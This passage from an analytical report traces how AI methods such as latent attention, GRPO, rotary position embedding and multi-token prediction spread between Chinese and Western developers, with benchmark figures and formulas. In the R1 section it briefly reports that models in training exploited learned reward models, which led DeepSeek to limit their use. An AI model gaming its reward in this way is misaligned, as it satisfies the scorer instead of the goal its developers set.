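| MLA | 576 | 7.0 GB | 242 |

MLA stores about 57 times fewer numbers than full attention, but most developers of large models had already stopped using full attention by 2024. It stores 3.6 times fewer than GQA with eight groups.

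Comparisons between real models mix MLA's saving with others. Zhao and colleagues calculate a cache of 70 kilobytes per token for V3 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses GQA. Of this 7.3-fold difference, a factor of 3.6 comes from MLA and a factor of 2.1 from V3 having 61 layers to Llama's 126. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives cache sizes at 128,000 tokens of 66.1 gigabytes for the same Llama model and 8.8 for DeepSeek-V2.

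DeepSeek's best-known figures for V2 are a cache 93.3 per cent smaller and a maximum generation speed 5.76 times higher than those of DeepSeek 67B, the company's earlier model, which used GQA with eight groups. The earlier model had 95 layers and stored 194,560 numbers per token, while V2 has 60 layers and stores 34,560, a reduction of 82 per cent. DeepSeek reached 93.3 per cent by also rounding the stored numbers to an average of 6 bits each, instead of 16. The increase in speed also has several causes, including V2's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 21 billion parameters for each token, while the older model uses all 67 billion.

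The quality tests in the V2 report isolate the effect of MLA better. DeepSeek trained two pairs of mixture-of-experts models, using full attention in one model of each pair and MLA in the other. In the larger pair, with about 250 billion parameters each, MLA raised the MMLU score from 57.5 to 59.0 and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 46.6 to 50.7, with 4 per cent of the cache. In the smaller pair, with about 16 billion parameters each, MMLU rose from 48.7 to 50.0, but C-Eval, a Chinese exam, fell from 51.6 to 50.9.

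In these tests, DeepSeek compared GQA with full attention in one kind of model and MLA with full attention in another, but did not compare MLA with GQA directly. Liu and colleagues, most of them at American universities, later ran that comparison with models of 2.9 billion parameters. Perplexity, for which lower is better, was 13.73 with MLA and 14.14 with GQA. Accuracy on common-sense questions was 58.8 per cent with MLA and 57.9 per cent with GQA. These results support DeepSeek's ranking, although the models were far smaller than any a leading laboratory would release.

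### Reasons to keep grouped-query attention

MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains. When a model generates text, each MLA head multiplies vectors of 576 entries to score a token, while each GQA head multiplies vectors of 128. As the last column of the table shows, the chip performs 242 multiplications for every stored number it reads with MLA, compared with 16 with GQA. The extra work adds little time if the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. But *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) finds that MLA can move attention towards the point where arithmetic becomes the limit, and that point depends on the chip.

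Z.ai ran into this problem when it adopted MLA for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters that it adapted to seven makes of Chinese chip. *GLM-5* (2026) says that DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number was wrong for other hardware. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and widened each from 192 entries to 256, which kept the computation for training the same and reduced the computation for generating text.

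MLA has another difficulty when a model runs on several chips, because operators often divide the attention heads among them. With GQA in eight groups on eight chips, each chip needs only its own group's key and value, or 256 numbers per token and layer. MLA's latent vector serves every head, so each chip has to load all 576 numbers. GQA therefore needs less than half as much memory traffic per chip, although one full copy of its cache is larger. An operator can avoid duplicating the latent vector by sending different conversations to different chips, provided there are enough users to keep them all busy.

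MLA can also be harder to train. Z.ai used the optimiser Muon, which evens out each update across a whole matrix of parameters. With Muon, MLA did worse than GQA with eight groups, scoring 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH and 33.5 against 38.5 on HumanEval. When Z.ai's researchers split the up-projection matrices by head and applied Muon to each piece separately, MLA's scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. GQA was still ahead on both tests and on school mathematics, though the researchers describe the result as matching GQA. Z.ai adopted MLA because its cache was less than a third the size of GQA's.

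Raschka has heard from colleagues that GQA works better, or is at least easier to tune, in models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters. This evidence is second-hand, and the experiment at 2.9 billion parameters suggests the opposite. Still, smaller models may gain less from latent attention because they have fewer heads, so full attention stores less to begin with, while the latent vector often stays at 512 entries.

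### Adopters in China, France and India

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the attention designs of 59 model releases up to September 2026. Eleven use MLA, alone or combined with something else, and all eleven are Chinese. Three are from DeepSeek, and the others are from Moonshot, Z.ai, the delivery company Meituan (which makes the LongCat models) and the MiniCPM project. According to Raschka, Moonshot kept DeepSeek's overall design for Kimi K2 (released in July 2025) and made it larger. Adoption is far from universal even in China. Alibaba has based its Qwen models on GQA and, more recently, on other mechanisms, and MiniMax returned to plain GQA for its M2 model after trying a different design.

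Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, selected the releases by hand and do not claim to cover everything. They leave out the most important Western adopter, Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released with open weights on 2 December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) says the model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The announcement does not name the attention design or mention DeepSeek. The evidence that the model uses MLA comes from people who examined it after release. Raschka lists it among the models with MLA. In *Mistral 3 large*, a discussion among users of the software llama.cpp, one participant described the model as essentially DeepSeek-V3's architecture with renamed components and added vision.

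DeepSeek's publications probably saved Mistral time. Mistral had not released a mixture of experts since its Mixtral series, and it could start from a design that DeepSeek had already tested at 671 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Mistral's new model. It still had to supply the data and chips and train the model itself. Mistral's announcement does not credit DeepSeek for the design.

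The Indian company Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model. Raschka takes this as a sign that MLA is an upgrade for developers to make as their models grow. Sarvam's choice also shows that a Chinese publication can help third countries, a benefit that a comparison of only American and Chinese gains would leave out.

### Thin evidence in the United States

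The clearest American adopter is the chipmaker AMD. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-billion-parameter model that AMD trained from scratch on its own chips and released in full, including the training code. They credit DeepSeek for MLA and several other parts, such as the bias method of balancing experts. The model also uses DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

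AMD added a gate to MLA, following a 2025 paper by Zihan Qiu and colleagues. The layer multiplies each entry of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token, so that it can suppress information that isn't useful for that token. In a trial on 200 billion tokens, the gate raised the average test score from 49.86 to 50.33. The trial compared two versions of MLA, so we can't tell from it whether AMD would have done worse with GQA. The memory saving from MLA is modest. Instella-MoE has 16 heads and stores 544 numbers per token and layer, which is 7.5 times fewer than full attention would need but slightly more than the 512 that GQA with two groups would store.

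Nous Research, another American group, chose MLA for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model it trained on computers connected over the internet. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the group calls this the largest distributed pre-training run ever and says it is moving on to several new models.

Neither model is near the frontier. No leading American laboratory has publicly said that it uses MLA, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their closed models. None of the Llama, Gemma or Nemotron releases in the inventory by Tan and colleagues uses it. Meta could have adopted MLA in Llama 4, which appeared in April 2025, eleven months after the V2 report, but it kept GQA. Raschka finds Llama 4's overall architecture very similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

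American developers had other ways to save memory. Google's Gemma 3 combines GQA with sliding windows. In five of every six layers, attention covers only the last 1,024 tokens, so those layers can discard older keys and values. At 128,000 tokens, this reduces the cache to about 17 per cent of what GQA alone would need. By comparison, replacing eight-group GQA with MLA in a model shaped like V3 reduces the cache to 28 per cent. Google reported that the windows had little effect on quality. When Z.ai added windows to half the layers of an existing model and trained it further, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 75.3 to 44.9 at 128,000 tokens. With carefully chosen layers, the score was 69.6. Google may have avoided such a loss by building the windows in from the start. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 replaces most attention layers with Mamba, an American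 design whose memory stays the same size however long the text is.

These alternatives suggest that Google and Nvidia would have done nearly as well without MLA, even if their engineers studied it closely. The benefit is clearer for companies that serve other people's models, because the smaller cache lets them run DeepSeek's models at a lower cost per user. American engineers have helped with this too. Nvidia wrote attention software for Mistral Large 3 on its Blackwell chips, and FlashAttention-3, a widely used American program, can carry out MLA's central step.

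### What came after MLA

MLA reduces the memory each token takes up in the cache, but a new token still has to be compared with every earlier one. DeepSeek reduced that work in V3.2 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A small component called the lightning indexer uses little compute to score the relevance of each earlier token, and the full attention calculation then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The model must still store the whole cache, because any token might become relevant later, so DSA complements MLA.

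A developer can add DSA to a finished model. Z.ai did so with GLM-5, first training the indexer for 1,000 steps and then the whole model on 20 billion tokens, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used. Z.ai says DSA reduces attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It also calls the method "lossless by construction", which its own results do not quite support. At 128,000 tokens, the score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 79.7 to 86.0, but the score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, fell from 66.3 to 63.0. In a smaller model, DSA lowered the RULER score at the same length by 0.35 points after full training and by almost 8 points when Z.ai had trained only the indexer.

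DeepSeek had replaced MLA by 2026. V4 uses two kinds of layer, CSA and HCA, which store coarser summaries of distant text and keep recent text in detail. V4.1-Flash also reuses some stored keys, values and search results from one layer in later layers. Moonshot kept MLA in only one of every four layers of Kimi K3, with a gate like AMD's. The other layers use a fixed-size memory. Of eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026, only Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still used MLA.

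American universities have worked on MLA's weakness when it runs across several chips. In 2025, Ted Zadouri and colleagues at Princeton proposed grouped latent attention, which splits the latent vector into two halves, each serving half the heads. Two chips can then hold one half each, and each chip loads 320 numbers per token and layer in a model shaped like V3. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) reports that grouped latent attention matches or improves on MLA's quality and runs considerably faster. In their work on low-rank attention, Liu and colleagues divide the vector into four parts, run attention on each separately and add the results. Each chip then loads 192 numbers. They measured text generation 2.8 times as fast as with MLA, and perplexity fell slightly, from 13.73 to 13.67.

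*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses MLA's need for a separate key to carry RoPE. It builds the keys of all heads from a few pairs of short vectors. One vector in each pair has an entry for each head, and the other has an entry for each component of a key. The model can apply RoPE's rotation to the second vector before storing it, so it needs no separate key. In the paper's tests, the design matched or beat both GQA and MLA. The team came from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in China and from Princeton and the University of California, Los Angeles. None of the 59 releases in the inventory uses this design or either of the two that split the latent vector.

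## GRPO and its spread to Western training

GRPO has spread much further in the West than MLA, probably in part because laboratories can apply it to models they have already trained or downloaded. Adopting MLA usually means training a new model, because developers choose an attention design before training. Many laboratories also already had software for the American algorithm that DeepSeek simplified to make GRPO.

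### PPO and its value network

That algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to make several updates from each batch of attempts, because gathering attempts takes time. But each update changes the system, and after a few it no longer behaves like the version that made the attempts. Further updates from the old batch can then ruin it.

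PPO limits how far one batch can move the system. In a language model, each token counts as one action. Let ρ*ₜ* be the probability that the current model gives to token *t*, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the answer. Let A*ₜ* be the advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ*ₜ* A*ₜ*, clip(ρ*ₜ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A*ₜ*)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, making it more likely increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing to gain. If the advantage is negative, making the token less likely stops paying off at 0.8. Taking the minimum keeps the limit from hiding mistakes. When a good token has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the update still corrects it.

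Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training without any limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it left the robot performing far worse than a random policy.

The baseline in PPO comes from a second network, the value network. In language-model training, this network predicts the final reward from the question and the part of the answer written so far. OpenAI used PPO this way to train InstructGPT from human preferences. The value network is usually about as large as the model itself, so a developer has to store and train two large networks. The reward is also hard to predict, because it normally arrives only at the end of an answer, and a model that reasons at length may revise what it wrote earlier. If a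 half-finished solution contains a mistake, the value network has to predict whether the model will correct it.

### Comparing answers with one another

At DeepSeek, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the value network. In GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each answer a reward r*ᵢ*. The advantage of answer *i* is

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

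The group's average does the job of the value network. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. With L*ᵢ* for the number of tokens in answer *i*, GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σ*ᵢ* (1/L*ᵢ*) Σ*ₜ* [min(ρ*ᵢₜ* A*ᵢ*, clip(ρ*ᵢₜ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A*ᵢ*) − β D*ᵢₜ*]

The clipped part comes from PPO. The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes drift away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. If *u* is the probability that the reference model gives to a token, divided by the current model's probability, then D = *u* − log *u* − 1. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

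When answers are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. For groups of four answers, the advantages are:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
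| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one answer in a group of G is correct, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the formula would divide zero by zero. Software avoids this by adding a tiny number to the denominator, so the advantages come out as zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

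GRPO saves the memory and computation of a second network, but it needs several answers to every question, and generating them takes much of the time in this kind of training. It also doesn't identify which step of a wrong answer was at fault, since all the tokens in an answer share one advantage. Shao and colleagues tried a version that scored each step separately. It did better in their tests, but it needs a reward model that can score individual steps.

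### The first trial, on school and competition mathematics

Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on 776,000 worked examples. The model wrote 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of competition problems. A learned reward model scored the answers. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH, a Chinese-language test, although the training questions were in English.

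GRPO contributed only a small part of the model's ability. DeepSeek started with a coding model that scored 12.5 per cent on MATH. Further training, largely on mathematical web pages, raised its score to 36.2 per cent, and the worked examples raised it to 46.8 per cent. GRPO then added five points. On a smaller model, GRPO did better than a simpler method in which the model imitates its own correct answers, but that comparison did not include PPO, the method GRPO was competing with.

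Shao and colleagues also examined how GRPO had improved the model by sampling many answers to each question before and after training. The majority answer was correct more often after training, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer did not rise. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model produce correct answers more reliably but had probably not improved its fundamental capabilities.

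### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek's next major use of GRPO, in the R1 model it released in January 2025, attracted far more attention. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, both built on the base version of V3. For one of them, R1-Zero, the researchers skipped the usual training on worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning. They suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model tried, partly because people often leave checking and backtracking out of their written solutions.

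R1-Zero received rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning and final answer between the required markers. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models here because they had seen models exploit them.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The maximum answer length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over several answers. Answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

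R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with several thousand readable examples of reasoning, then ran GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them. A final round of GRPO combined rule-based rewards with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model being trained to exploit them.

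These additional stages hardly changed R1's performance in mathematics. It scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, two points above R1-Zero and about level with the 79.2 that OpenAI had reported for its reasoning model o1. The stages made a large difference elsewhere, raising the score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, from 46.6 to 83.3. The first examples temporarily lowered accuracy on AIME, which fell to 59.0 per cent after the early stages before recovering.

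DeepSeek says R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours and that R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000, which would cost $294,000 at the rental price it had assumed for V3. The combined total is about 5 per cent of the chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3. A laboratory without V3 or a similar base model would have had to pay for one first.

Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. PPO's λ setting determines how much the advantage relies on the value network's later predictions versus the answer's final reward. At 0.95, the default in most public software, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH. At 1.0, where the advantage is the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that token, PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's main benefit in this test was therefore convenience, because it needed neither a second network nor a search for the right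 λ.

### Two biases and a loss of variety

Researchers in Singapore soon found faults in GRPO's formula. One, described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes from dividing by an answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 500 tokens and the other has 5,000, each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the correction that each token of the short one does. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers grow longer. This bias may have caused some of the lengthening in R1-Zero's answers that people had taken for deeper thought.

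The fault is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five public PPO implementations they examined divide by the length of the answer, although PPO's original formula does not. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it does no harm because every text fills a window of the same length.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates another bias. In a group of eight answers, it doubles the differences between rewards if half the answers are correct, and triples them if only one is. Questions that are very hard or very easy for the model thus count for more than those in between. Other researchers have worked out that training without the division maximises p, the model's chance of solving a question, while training with it, using large groups, maximises 2 arcsin √p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on this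 result. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Questions that the model almost never solves therefore get about five times the weight, which a developer might welcome, but so do questions that it almost always gets right.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, where "Dr." stands for "done right". A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and was about as accurate. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and it scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024.

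Liu and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.2 per cent over five mathematics tests when they gave it only the question, but 0.0 when they wrapped the question in the instructions that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A laboratory that starts from those instructions can therefore report a large gain from reinforcement learning, much of which only restores an ability that the instructions had suppressed. Liu and colleagues also ran the base version of V3 and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" and checked its own work before DeepSeek had trained it with GRPO.

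GRPO can also make a model's answers too similar. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) explains that when answers are nearly identical, their rewards are too, so the advantages shrink towards zero and learning stalls. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong ran into this problem when they tried to repeat DeepSeek's results. In *DAPO* (2025), they attributed it partly to PPO's clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it hits the limit, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Unusual words that might begin a new line of reasoning therefore become more likely only slowly.

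They raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. The difference compounds over repeated updates. After ten rounds at the limit, a token with an initial probability of 0.01 would reach 0.062 under the old rule and 0.118 under the new one. They also dropped the KL penalty and gave every token in the batch equal weight, so tokens in long answers no longer counted for less than those in short ones. If all 16 answers to a question were right, or all were wrong, they discarded the question and drew another, so that the model could learn from every question in the batch. The table shows how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored on AIME 2024 as they added each change.

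| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual settings | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same Qwen model, and the DAPO team passed that in half the training steps. The test has only 30 problems, and the gain from each change may depend on the order in which the team added the changes, so the total gain is more informative than any single row.

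The DAPO team took the gap between 30 and 47 as a sign that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report. One may have been the clipping limit, ε. In the revised R1 report, DeepSeek gives ε as 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect, and there was in practice no lower limit. Guo and colleagues note that a lower value of ε cut off learning for many tokens, and credit their colleague Zhibin Gou with the idea of a large limit. ByteDance's researchers had to find their own remedy, which they published with their code and data.

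### Western adopters and what they changed

Mistral used GRPO for its first reasoning models, released in June 2025. *Magistral* (2025) cites earlier work on adapting GRPO to reasoning, including DAPO and the paper from Singapore. Mistral kept the comparison within a group and the clipped objective, but adopted DAPO's higher upper clipping limit to keep unlikely but useful reasoning steps from disappearing. It also removed the KL penalty, reasoning that the model drifts far from the reference model anyway and that keeping a second copy in memory was not worth the computing resources. DeepSeek had already weakened the penalty for R1-Zero by cutting its coefficient, β, to 0.001, a fortieth of the value in the DeepSeekMath trial, and replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

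For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 started from GRPO and made more changes, which it listed. It discarded groups whose rewards were all the same and used the higher clipping limit. It also gave every token equal weight and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which removes both biases that Liu and colleagues had described. It added truncated importance sampling to correct for small differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them. Ai2 also extended program-checked rewards from mathematics to other tasks, for example by running code against test cases. Because its code and data are public, Olmo 3 is the best documented case of an American developer building on GRPO.

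Microsoft and Nvidia also used GRPO. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from April 2025, to imitate answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. It then produced a stronger version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by adding a short round of GRPO on about 6,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended on each answer's correctness and length. Nvidia applied GRPO to a much larger model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and used it again for Nemotron 3 Nano at the end of 2025.

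All four companies and institutes adopted GRPO's method of comparing answers within a group. Mistral and Ai2, at least, dropped much of the rest of DeepSeek's formula. They took their fixes largely from ByteDance and Tsinghua, and Ai2 also drew on work by researchers in Singapore. A Western developer who uses GRPO today therefore relies on several Asian groups, not only DeepSeek.

GRPO remained common in published research in late 2026, usually with some of these repairs. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a typical September paper on choosing questions at the edge of a model's ability, reports eight answers per question, an upper clipping limit raised to 1.28 in some runs, and a KL penalty of nearly or exactly zero. In November, Ai2's developers still discussed GRPO as a way to train mixture-of-experts models, in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). They point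 out that much of the engineering lies outside the algorithm. The software must generate answers, check them, and keep copying the updated weights to the chips that generate the answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, sorts the many variants of GRPO by which of its five parts they alter. MC-GRPO, for instance, replaces the group's mean reward with the median, because in groups of two to four answers one odd reward can shift the mean a lot. S-GRPO rewards a model for stopping early when it already has the right answer, which shortened answers by 35 to 61 per cent with no loss of accuracy. This evidence comes from universities and developers who publish their methods, so it does not cover the leading American laboratories.

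### What the West had without DeepSeek

GRPO's central idea had been published in the West before DeepSeek used it. In 2019, Wouter Kool and colleagues in Amsterdam proposed comparing each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere applied this "leave-one-out" baseline to language models in February 2024, the same month as the DeepSeekMath paper. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, this method gives each correct attempt an advantage of 2/3, which is its reward of 1 minus the others' average of 1/3. Subtracting the average of all four, as GRPO does, gives 1/2. For G attempts, the first result is always G/(G − 1) times the second, or 4/3 here, and a developer can offset this difference by adjusting the learning rate.

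Liu and colleagues point out this equivalence for their own corrected version. Division by the standard deviation set GRPO's advantage apart from the leave-one-out method, and Ai2 removed that division. Its revised algorithm calculated advantages essentially as Cohere had described, inside OpenAI's clipped objective. Ai2 could therefore have assembled nearly the same algorithm from Western papers even if DeepSeek had never published GRPO.

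In November 2024, two months before R1, Nathan Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 described the other main ingredient of R1, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in their paper on the Tülu 3 models. They rewarded a model only when a program could confirm that its answer was correct, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. DeepSeek probably reached this idea independently. Its work on R1 must have been well under way by then, and the R1 report credits the rule-based rewards for mathematics to Junxiao Song, who also proposed GRPO. Ai2 used PPO with a value network, and applied it as a last stage after extensive training on examples.

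In February 2025, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO in the final stage of its 8-billion-parameter Tülu model and reported better results across the board. This was close to a direct test of what GRPO added, but Ai2 changed other settings at the same time. DeepSeek's own comparison, in which a well-tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO, suggests that those changes may account for a good part of the improvement.

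*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that combining GRPO with checkable rewards raises a model's chance of success above that of the reference model. The proof cannot establish the size of the increase. R1-Zero demonstrated it in practice, when a long run on a strong base model, with no worked examples, raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Before January 2025 a developer could have read about PPO, the leave-one-out baseline and Ai2's rewards without knowing that such a run would produce so large a gain. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, but it had not published the method, so other developers learned from R1 which of the possible methods justified the computing power.

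The replications that followed fit this view. Within about two months, several groups had repeated parts of the R1-Zero result on smaller models. Liu and colleagues note that two of these projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used PPO. Both set out to reproduce DeepSeek's experiment but did not need its algorithm, GRPO, to do so.

A developer with a weak base model could follow the R1 report closely and still get little from it. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, with 3 billion parameters, it barely improved at mathematics. It gained much more when they first trained it further on mathematical text.

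The GRPO formula probably gave Western developers who already had PPO running only a small advantage, mainly by reducing memory use and tuning. R1 helped more, perhaps saving several months for companies such as Mistral, which released its first reasoning models five months later. OpenAI had much less to learn from R1's demonstration because it had announced o1 four months earlier, though its engineers may still have found useful details in the report.

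## Techniques that crossed more than once

Western and Asian groups both contributed to GRPO and to several other techniques. These cases offer some evidence of how long a developer would have had to wait if an earlier group had kept its work private.

### Rotary position embedding

Attention compares tokens without regard to their order, so a model needs another way to represent each token's position. The original transformer added a position-dependent pattern to each token's vector. Later researchers tried to encode the distance between two tokens instead, which is usually more informative. Jianlin Su and five colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published one such method, RoPE, in April 2021.

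The method is easiest to see when queries and keys have only two entries, so that each is an arrow on a flat page. RoPE turns the query at position *i* by *i* times a fixed angle θ, and the key at position *j* by *j* times θ. If φ is the angle from the key to the query before turning, the attention score is proportional to

(R*ᵢ* q) · (R*ⱼ* k) = |q| |k| cos(φ + (*i* − *j*)θ)

where R*ᵢ* is the rotation at position *i*. Only the distance *i* − *j* appears on the right. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and both arrows start as (1, 0). A query at position 5 turns to (−0.87, 0.5) and a key at position 3 turns to (0, 1), and their product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the arrows are (0, −1) and (−0.87, −0.5), and the product is again 0.5.

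Real queries and keys are longer, so RoPE divides their entries into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. With 64 entries there are 32 pairs. The fastest rotates by about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a full rotation. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones encode distances across a long document.

*The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) reports that in the first experiments, Su's model did better than the original transformer at translation and learned faster than Google's BERT in pre-training, but clearly beat BERT on only three of six language tests. Other researchers still adopted the method quickly. By July 2021, *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) had applied it to speech recognition.

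In February 2023, Meta used RoPE, a method from Shenzhen, in LLaMA. The LLaMA paper credits Su and colleagues with the method and names GPTNeo, a model family from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as the inspiration for using it. RoPE then returned to China through developers who copied LLaMA's design. They could have learned of the method without Meta, but LLaMA showed that it worked in a large model.

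RoPE crossed again when developers wanted models to handle longer texts. In training on 4,096 tokens, the slowest pairs never complete a turn, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. In 2023 Bowen Peng of Nous Research and colleagues published YaRN, which slows those pairs down and leaves the fast ones unchanged. DeepSeek, which cites Su for RoPE and Peng for YaRN, applied YaRN to the small key that carries position in MLA. With RoPE's standard speeds and DeepSeek's settings, the 11 fastest of that key's 32 pairs keep their speed, the 9 slowest turn 40 times more slowly, and the other 12 slow by smaller factors. Two short rounds of training then extended V3's limit from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000, using 119,000 chip-hours, about 4 per cent of the total.

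Raschka counts the change from absolute positions to rotary position embedding (RoPE) among the few general changes in language-model design since 2019. Work on RoPE continues in both directions. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), Chen, Yue and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, call it a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data. They rewrote the calculation as matrix multiplications, which run faster on AI chips than splitting and rejoining vectors.

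### Multi-token prediction

In April 2024 researchers at Meta trained language models to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model *n* output heads, which share all the earlier layers. At each position *t* the first head predicts the next token, the second head the one after that, and so on. Training minimises

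loss = −Σ*ₜ* [log P(x*ₜ₊₁* | x₁ … x*ₜ*) + … + log P(x*ₜ₊ₙ* | x₁ … x*ₜ*)]

Setting *n* to 1 gives ordinary training. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the extra terms help by putting more weight on decisions that shape the rest of a text. If one token is hard to predict, the tokens that follow from it are also hard to predict from any earlier point, and the model is penalised for all of them. They calculate that with four heads, such a decision has a weight of 10, while an inconsequential token has a weight of 4.

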